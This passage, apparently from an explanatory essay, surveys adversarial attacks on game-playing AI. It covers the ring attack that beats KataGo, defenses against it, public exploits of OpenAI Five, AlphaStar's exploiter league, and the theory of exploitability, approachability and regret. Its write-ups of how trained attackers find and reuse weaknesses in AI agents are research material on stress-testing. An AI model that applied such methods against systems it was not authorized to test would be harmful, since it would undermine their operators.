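| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear. Searching beyond about 600 steps didn't help the attacker, which suggests that its strength comes from predicting KataGo's moves rather than from searching further ahead.

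### A strategy fitted to one opponent

The same attacker loses to human amateurs, which completes a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. The spinning-top experiments found few cycles among the strongest agents, but they didn't include agents trained only to beat one particular opponent.

An experienced Go player who watched the attacker's games noticed how closely it had adapted to KataGo. For much of a game, the attacker's position is lost against correct play. After a mistake by KataGo gives it a won position, it often blunders several times and returns to a lost one before winning. In the terms used for solved games, it moves in and out of its winning region. It still wins because KataGo rarely punishes these blunders, which is also why it never learned to avoid them.

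This explains why the attacker did poorly against other programs that misjudge the same rings. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. These programs choose differently among moves that look equally good, and some of those moves happen to stop the attack.

People can use the strategy more flexibly than the attacker does. One of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and then, without computer help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several of the best Go programs, including the Chinese program FineArt. The Go player who noticed the attacker's blunders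 also observed that people who reach a won position usually close off every chance of a comeback. The human version therefore depends less on how a particular program replies.

### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped working, and it lost all 50 games against a 2023 version that searched only 32 steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions. It used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same 2023 version searching 4,096 steps.

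*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defenses against newly trained attackers. The first was the KataGo developers' method, which by then included more positions and over twice as much training on them.

The second defense was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained an attacker against the latest defender, then trained the defender further, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Earlier Go programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighboring areas, and KataGo's main developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge.

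| Defense | New attacker | Defender's search steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 | Uses a different trick, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 | Uses a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from ring positions, May 2024 | Uses a larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
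| Nine-round arms race | Trained separately afterwards | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Trained separately afterwards | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker with more training | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives a marker for moves that this rule makes illegal, so it had the information needed to avoid the trap.

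In the arms race, each defender learned to beat the latest attacker in over 95% of games at 256 search steps, and the final defender also beat nearly all the earlier attackers. But the defenders seem to have learned to handle particular rings rather than the danger of rings in general. The new rings differ in size and in the shape of the stones inside them, which makes little difference to a human player. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so the defender faced only a few.

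The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but it almost never succeeded when the defender searched 4,096 steps. The vision transformer's result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play another likely cause, because an agent that meets only players like itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

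### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI had invited people to look for such weaknesses in its own programs. In August 2017, its one-on-one Dota 2 bot beat the professional Sumail 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that visitors to a tournament then played over 1,000 games against the bot and found three kinds of trick that beat it. In one, the player repeatedly drew the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell.

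OpenAI Five faced a larger test in April 2019, when 3,193 teams played 7,257 public games against it over four days. Berner and colleagues report that the humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes as soon as the teams had chosen their characters. Without these games, its win rate falls from 99.4% to 99.0%, or 4,075 wins in 4,117 games. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

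Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, and one of them won ten games in a row. That left at most 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at least 24 of them won only once. Most of the winning teams had apparently not found a method they could repeat, unlike the team with ten straight wins.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes the human players' plan. They avoided large fights, where OpenAI Five was strong, and spread out to attack buildings across the map. They intercepted OpenAI Five's soldiers before they reached the human base, so the buildings there stayed protected by a rule that makes them much harder to destroy. They also used invisibility to escape, which OpenAI Five handled badly, and bought items that helped them destroy OpenAI Five's main building quickly once they could reach it. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, according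 to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so OpenAI Five could not adapt from the first of these games to the tenth.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploits that work against hand-written game bots. That seems fair, since the successful plan took coordination and skill. But four days of human play is a much less thorough search than Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo, because no team could practice against a private copy of OpenAI Five or train a program against one. The 99% record shows that weaknesses were hard for people to find in that time, and the ten straight losses show that a team that found one could use it to win repeatedly.

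### Training with exploiters

DeepMind trained AlphaStar partly against opponents that look for its weaknesses. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which each player builds an economy and an army. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares these opponents to a friend who helps someone practice by exposing their flaws, without trying to become good against everyone.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a "league" of three kinds of agent:

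- Main agents train to beat everyone. They play against themselves and past members of the league, and most often against the members that give them trouble.
- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to a network that imitates human players, which encourages them to find different strategies. An exploiter can win with a strategy that has an obvious counter if the main agents don't know that counter, and the main agents then have to learn it.

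The full training ran for 44 days, but Vinyals and colleagues used a smaller experiment to test how much the exploiters contributed. Main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1540 against a set of test opponents. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. By the Elo formula, an agent rated 1824 would score about 84% against one rated 1540.

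Playing under anonymous accounts, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The anonymity kept people from preparing for it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games don't directly measure how it would do against someone who played it repeatedly. The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were getting harder to exploit, but could also mean that the exploiters weren't good enough at finding the remaining weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* supports this second possibility, reporting that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

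### Equal strength and unequal exploitability

Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports an experiment that first appeared in 2024 and compared league training with simpler methods in *Street Fighter II*. Both sides played the same character. After training, the researchers froze the best agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it. The table gives separate results for agents on the left and right of the screen.

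| How the agent trained | Rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the current opponent | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one side learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Against all past opponents equally | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Against a calculated mixture of past opponents | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| In a league with exploiters | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

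On the left side, league training raised the rating by about 600 points compared with training against the current opponent, but reduced the exploiter's win rate by only two percentage points. This league was far smaller than AlphaStar's, so the result doesn't show how exploitable AlphaStar would have been. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

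Agents of equal strength can also differ widely in exploitability, as Rubin (2026) found in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, which studies the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The game's champion program, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin built an agent that samples possible arrangements of the hidden cards, searches for a good turn and picks the plan that does best on average. One version was practically even with ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their games. Rubin then trained attackers against frozen copies of the agents. The attackers won 90.1% of their games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against a version of the search agent.

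The two tests used different versions of the search agent. In the even match, the agent sampled 64 arrangements without knowing the opponent's deck. The version against which the attacker won only 61.9% of games sampled 16 and knew the deck. When the agent took 64 samples and knew the deck, the attacker won 69.3%. Rubin ran each attack only once, so the difference between 16 and 64 samples may be chance, but both of the attacker's win rates are far below the 90.1% it won against ByteRL. They are still lower bounds, because a different training method might find a better attack on the search agent.

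How an agent picks its final move also affects how easily an opponent can exploit it, especially when both players move at once. In *PokaiTrainer* (2026), an agent for competitive Pokémon battles calculates a probability for each available move. If the agent always plays the most probable move, an opponent who knows its strategy gains an average of 0.117 per decision, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is +1. If the agent instead picks moves at random according to those probabilities, the gain falls to 0.0004. The agent that alternated lanes in the token game had the same problem, and tossing a coin solved it.

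Choosing moves at random helps only if the probabilities are good. Another version of the Pokémon agent used a different search method and did about as well against fixed opponents. An informed opponent could exploit this version however the agent chose its moves. The agent was most exploitable when it sampled moves from its own probabilities, because it then often played moves that a best response could punish.

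### Holes in the basin or a narrower target?

KataGo's losses could mean that its basin has holes, or that "win against anyone" was never its target.

The failures do look like holes in several respects. KataGo is often winning when it goes wrong, and most of its known failures involve one type of position. Wang and colleagues compared its network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. The activity differed clearly in only a few parts of one layer, and training against the ring attack had changed the same parts. This suggests a fairly specific defect in how the network judges rings.

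Researchers can search for such weaknesses without training an opponent to reach them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this for TiZero, a program that plays video-game football. The method groups game situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in. It repeatedly alters the situations in each group and keeps those where TiZero does worst compared with a reference player. This produces a collection of starting positions that TiZero plays badly, including some that involve the offside rule, but it doesn't show whether an opponent could bring them about in a normal match.

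The argument that these agents have a narrower target than beating any opponent rests on how they were trained. KataGo's network learns from games against itself. Rings almost never arise in those games, so a network that misjudges them can get nearly as good a training score as one that judges them correctly. Tseng and colleagues' defenders beat the attackers they had trained with but lost to new ones. An agent whose target was only to beat the opponents it saw in training would produce the same record.

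KataGo's search makes this second explanation less convincing. The search scores finished games by the rules, whoever the opponent is. When KataGo searches more, the attacker's win rate falls from 97% to 72%, although KataGo never trained against that attacker. If more search helps an agent beat an unfamiliar opponent, it seems reasonable to say that its target is winning and its knowledge is incomplete. Whether a position is a hole then depends on the opponent. For example, the empty board is in KataGo's actual basin when it plays a professional but not when it plays the attacker.

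This argument doesn't apply to OpenAI Five, which plays without search. Its policy contains whatever worked in its training games, and no part of the program checks a planned action against the rules for winning. When invisible opponents got past it and attacked its buildings, more time to calculate would not have helped. Its policy fits the description "win against teams that play in familiar ways" at least as well as "win against anyone".

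## What can an agent guarantee against an opponent that keeps adapting?

KataGo and OpenAI Five kept the same policy while their opponents looked for weaknesses, so a method that won once could win again. In a long series of games, an agent can avoid this either by playing a policy that no opponent can beat on average or by continuing to learn during the series, as its opponent does.

### A policy with nothing to exploit

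Suppose two players play many rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If an agent always plays rock, an opponent that adapts will soon play paper every time. If the agent instead picks each move with probability 1/3, it averages 0 whatever the opponent does, because against any move, one of its three choices wins, one draws and one loses. The opponent can use the same mixture, so the agent can't guarantee more than 0, and 0 is the value of the game. But the mixture also averages only 0 against weak opponents, such as one who plays rock every round.

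John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a policy that guarantees the game value, v. By his *minimax theorem*,

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v

Here x and y are mixed policies, which choose between moves at random with set probabilities, and u is the agent's average payoff. On the left, the agent reveals its policy and the opponent replies. On the right, the opponent reveals its policy first. The order makes no difference with mixed policies, but if the players had to reveal single moves, whoever went first would lose every round of rock-paper-scissors. *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem* (Dantzig, 1956) credits von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with showing that a player who always uses the same pure strategy is usually at a disadvantage.

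Like Zermelo's theorem for chess, the minimax theorem shows that a single policy can guarantee a minimum result against every opponent. It also covers games with simultaneous moves and hidden information, but it guarantees only the average result, not the result of any one game.

### Approaching a target on average

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, extended the theory to games whose payoffs have several parts. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give a simple example. The agent picks a number x between 0 and 1 while the opponent picks a number y. The payoff is the pair (x, y), and the agent wants x to equal y. If it knew y, it could choose the same number, but no single x works against every y.

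Over a long series, the agent can bring its average close to the opponent's by playing 0 in the first round and then always copying the opponent's previous number. After T rounds, the players' totals differ only by the opponent's last number, so their averages differ by at most 1/T. An opponent who alternates between 1 and 0 can keep the agent from ever matching its number, but the averages still converge to each other.

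Blackwell's theorem generalizes this. The state is the running average of the payoffs, and a set is *approachable* if the agent has a rule that drives the distance between this average and the set to zero, whatever the opponent plays. In lecture notes from Columbia University, Kroer presents this as a contest in which the opponent tries to keep the average away from the set. The theorem applies to sets that are closed (they include their edges) and convex (they include the straight line between any two of their points). Such a set is approachable exactly when, for every mixed action of the opponent, the agent has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set.

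This condition lets the agent see the opponent's mixture before replying. The agent can't do that in the game itself, but over a long series it can still bring the average close to the set. The distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, which is the best rate any method can guarantee in general, according to *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025). If the condition fails, the opponent has a mixed action for which no reply lands in the set, and can keep the average a fixed distance away by repeating it.

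*Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) explains that the minimax theorem is a special case of approachability. When the payoff is a single number, the agent can make its average payoff approach the set of numbers at or above v, the value of the game.

### Learning from regret

Blackwell also saw that his theorem leads to a method of learning. An agent's *regret* for a move is how much more it would have scored by playing that move in every round, if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. The agent's target is an average regret of zero or less for every move. This target meets Blackwell's condition because an agent that knew the opponent's mixture could play the best move against it and have an expected regret of zero or less for every move. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) sets out Blackwell's own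 version, which tracks the agent's average payoff and the frequencies of the opponent's moves. The target in that version is an average payoff at least as high as the best reply to those frequencies would earn.

*Regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, is a simple way to approach this target. The agent plays each move with probability proportional to that move's total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it plays every move with equal probability. In this example, the opponent plays rock twice and then switches to scissors. The scores are averages over the agent's random choice.

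| Round | Agent plays | Opponent plays | Agent's score | Total regret for rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each move with probability 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | Paper | Rock | 1 | −1, 1, −3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1, 1, −2 |
| 4 | Rock or paper, 1/2 each | Scissors | 0 | 2, 0, −2 |
| 5 | Rock | | | |

To see why this works against every opponent, let R be the list of total regrets with negative values set to zero, and let u be the payoffs of the three moves in the next round. The agent plays move i with probability pᵢ = Rᵢ / ΣR, so its score is Σpu and the new regret for move i is uᵢ − Σpu. Then

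Σ Rᵢ(uᵢ − Σpu) = ΣRu − (ΣR)(Σpu) = 0

Whatever the opponent plays, the new regrets are at right angles to R. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of R therefore grows each round by at most the squared length of the new regrets, which is never more than 5 in rock-paper-scissors. After T rounds, the length is at most √(5T), so the average regret is at most √(5/T). This bound is 0.1 after 500 rounds and 0.01 after 50,000.

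In any series of rock-paper-scissors, at least one move would have averaged 0 or more, because the payoffs of the three moves add up to zero in every round. The agent's average score is therefore at least −√(5/T), which approaches the game value of 0 as T grows. Unlike the even mixture, the agent can also average more than 0 against weak opponents. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper would earn 0.25 per round, so the agent's average approaches at least 0.25.

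The definition of regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, a serious limitation against an adaptive opponent, who would have moved differently if the agent had. Suppose the opponent always plays the move that beats the agent's previous one. The agent could win every round by repeating scissors, paper, rock. The opponent would then play all three moves equally often, so playing any single move throughout would have averaged 0 against them. An agent that averaged 0 against those moves would therefore have no regret, even though it could have won every round.

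### Approachability and Flint's definition

Blackwell's theorem matches Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with an adversary added to the definition, more closely than most mathematical results do. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) uses the term "target set", and the 2021 work on queues describes the average as approaching a set "under adversarial perturbations".

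| Flint's definition | Blackwell's theorem |
|---|---|
| State | The average payoff so far and the number of rounds |
| Target set | A closed convex set of average payoffs |
| Basin | Every average payoff that the series could have reached |
| Perturbation | The opponent's choice in every round |
| Tendency to reach the target | The distance to the target falls to zero, at a known rate |

Here the basin includes every possible average. If someone overwrote the average after 100 rounds, the error would carry a tenth of its original weight after 1,000 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000, while the agent's rule would keep moving the average towards the target. The theorem holds even when the opponent knows the agent's rule and disturbs the average in every round, so it covers the case in which the reviewer's objection to Flint failed.

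The main limitation is that the target applies to a whole series rather than to any one game. An agent can approach an average of 0 while losing thousands of rounds, and later wins offset those losses only in the average. The opponent also limits which targets the agent can reach. In a fair game without draws, the opponent can hold the agent to winning half its games, so the agent can approach a 50% win rate but not 60%.

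The stability comes partly from averaging, since no single round can move a long-run average very far. But averaging can't explain the whole result, because the average of an agent that always plays rock changes just as slowly, and a competent opponent still brings it down to −1.

The theorem would apply to Go if we treated each complete policy as a single move in a much larger game, but no agent could keep a separate regret total for every policy.

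### An opponent who knows how the agent learns

Learning can itself be a weakness if the opponent can predict it. If an agent always plays the move that would have done best so far, an opponent who knows this can win every round of rock-paper-scissors.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculate how much an opponent can gain from a less predictable learner. Their learner uses *multiplicative weights*, which makes the probability of each move proportional to

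e^(η × the total payoff this move would have earned so far)

The learning rate, η, controls how quickly the learner shifts towards moves that have done well. The opponent knows how the learner adjusts and plans the whole series in advance. In an idealized version where play is continuous, the opponent's total gain above the game value is at most ln(m)/η, where m is the number of moves available to the learner. This limit doesn't rise with the length of the series.

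For example, suppose the learner has a fourth move in rock-paper-scissors that loses to everything, and η is 0.1. The limit is ln(4)/0.1, or about 13.9 points. Over a long series of this game, the opponent's gain is smaller and approaches ln(m/k)/η, where k is the number of the learner's moves that are equally good replies to the opponent's even mixture. Here k is 3, because rock, paper and scissors all average 0 against that mixture. The opponent therefore gains about 2.9 points while the learner finds out that the fourth move is bad. Without the fourth move, m and k are both 3, and the opponent gains nothing against a learner that starts from the even mixture.

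When play proceeds in separate rounds, the learner also reacts one round late. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, this delay lets the opponent gain at most another ηT/2. Raising the learning rate η shortens the period of early mistakes but increases the possible loss from the delay. If we know only that the learner has three moves and will play 10,000 rounds, a learning rate of about 0.015 minimizes the combined limit on the opponent's gain. An opponent who knows the learner's rule perfectly can then gain at most 148 points, or about 0.015 per round.

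This protection depends on the game being zero-sum. Assos and colleagues describe earlier results showing that in some other games, the opponent's extra gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Two learners may never settle

When both players learn, the best policy for each keeps changing as the other adapts. If one plays rock too often, the other shifts towards paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first player. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a large family of learners, including multiplicative weights, can cycle like this forever. The result holds in continuous time for zero-sum games that have an *equilibrium* (a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone) in which both players use all their moves. From almost any start, the learners return arbitrarily close to their initial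 policies again and again. Averaged over time, their policies still converge to an equilibrium.

The proof describes each learner by the differences between the total payoffs of its moves. As the learners play, a small ball of starting points in the space of these differences changes shape but keeps the same volume. A second quantity, which measures how far the learners are from equilibrium, also stays constant, so they orbit the equilibrium without getting closer. The narrowing that Flint's definition requires therefore doesn't happen.

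Some games allow part of this narrowing. If we add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that loses to the other three, the learners gradually abandon it and then circle among the original moves. The set of policies that avoid the bad move is a target, but no single policy in it is. Mertikopoulos and colleagues find that these learners settle on a single pair of policies only if the game has just one equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomness.

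In separate rounds, the learners can even move further apart. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Let x and y be the amounts by which their probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. If both players adjust at the same time with a step size of 0.1, then

x′ = x + 0.1y and y′ = y − 0.1x

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², grows by 1% per step, so the distance doubles about every 140 steps until one of the probabilities reaches its limit.

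A small change reverses this. Each player first calculates a trial step, then makes its real adjustment in response to the other's trial policy. The squared distance then shrinks by about 1% per step, so the distance halves about every 140 steps. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method of this kind converges at a steady percentage rate in zero-sum games.

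The order of updates can matter as much as the learning rule. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a learner converge to an equilibrium if they update in turn, but not if they update simultaneously from the same start. A target set in the space of policies therefore depends on both learners and their update schedule, so we can't find it by studying one learner alone.

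Learners' current policies can also take much longer to approach equilibrium than their average policies. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies learners that see only their own payoffs. Over T rounds, the error in their average policies can fall in proportion to T^(−1/2), but the error in their current policies can't be guaranteed to fall faster than T^(−1/4). At those rates, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds for the average policies and 10,000 times as many for the current ones. This happens because when one player gets close to equilibrium, the other's moves all earn nearly the same, so the other player has little to learn from.

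### Gaining from weak opponents without becoming one

An agent that exploits a weak opponent usually has to become exploitable itself. One such opponent is the player from earlier who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Agent's chances of rock, paper, scissors | Average gain against this opponent | Average loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
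| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/9, 7/9, 1/9 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The policy that plays paper with probability 7/9 is a blend of the even mixture and always playing paper. The policy that never plays scissors gains just as much with half the risk, because it plays rock often enough to limit its losses if the opponent switches to scissors.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* applies the same idea to Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent starts with an equilibrium policy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations. When the counts clearly differ from equilibrium play, the agent models the opponent using the smallest deviation from equilibrium that fits the data. It then solves a modified game in which the opponent follows this model part of the time and plays freely otherwise.

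Before using the resulting policy, the agent calculates the best response to it and rejects the policy if its exploitability exceeds a limit, here 0.15 chips per hand. This check doesn't use the opponent model, so an error in that model can reduce the agent's gains but can't raise its expected loss above the limit. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the policy and adapts to it.

The researchers tested the agent against 24 weak opponents for 800 hands each.

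| Method | Average gain per hand late in the series | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof of a profit, then play a full best response to the model | 0.034 | No calculated limit |
| Play a best response to the model half the time and equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Check every policy against the budget | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Play a best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

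The agent with the budget gained almost as much as the half-and-half blend at less than a tenth of the risk. But with perfect knowledge, it would have earned more than five times as much, and it profited from only 13 of the 24 opponents. Small deviations spread over many decisions can take around 1,000 observations to confirm, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations of each kind of situation. Of the 12 opponents with such deviations, the agent acted against one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

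The budget mattered most against adaptive opponents. One of them feigned a weakness, waited for the agent to exploit it and then switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 without the budget. The budget check needs an exact best response, which takes three milliseconds to calculate in Leduc hold'em but is infeasible to calculate in Go.

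*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) instead trains a neural network that takes as input the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. The network trained against its own earlier versions and hand-written weak players, such as a "maniac" who nearly always raises. The table shows its average winnings per hand of Leduc hold'em, in big blinds (the standard betting unit). The last row averages the published limits for the individual opponents.

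| Policy | Weak opponents from training | New weak opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record of earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem with the record | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |

The record of earlier hands roughly doubles the winnings, even against new opponents. Equilibrium play also makes a profit here, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, because poker players can make plain mistakes such as folding a winning hand. But it doesn't exploit every weakness: in Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, two of the weak players break even against the equilibrium policy, although a best response would win a quarter of a chip per hand from each.

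AlphaExploitem nearly breaks even against an equilibrium policy, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it remains strong. But this result is weak evidence of how exploitable it is. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses each move at random with equal probability, yet no policy is more exploitable. Measuring AlphaExploitem's exploitability would require a best response to AlphaExploitem itself. Murgoci and colleagues also acknowledge that their test opponents don't adapt. One switches between two styles, but does so every 50 hands regardless of what AlphaExploitem plays.

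### Libratus's overnight repairs

Both sides adapted during a poker match in January 2017. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days and won by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. Nguyen and colleagues, who include Sandholm, describe it as a landmark for methods based on regret matching.

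Players can bet almost any amount, so the game is far too large to solve in full. Libratus calculated its basic strategy in advance for a limited choice of bet sizes and treated any other early bet as one of these. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and looked for bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night, Libratus selected bet sizes that they had used often and that were far from the ones it had already solved, calculated replies to them and added the replies to its strategy.

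The professionals were looking for a best response to one particular program. Libratus used their bets to decide which gaps in its strategy to fill, but it calculated replies meant to hold up against any opponent and didn't try to exploit the professionals' mistakes. It could therefore adapt without the risk that comes with exploiting an opponent. There was no comparison match in which Libratus left the gaps unfilled, so the result doesn't show how much filling them contributed to its winning margin.
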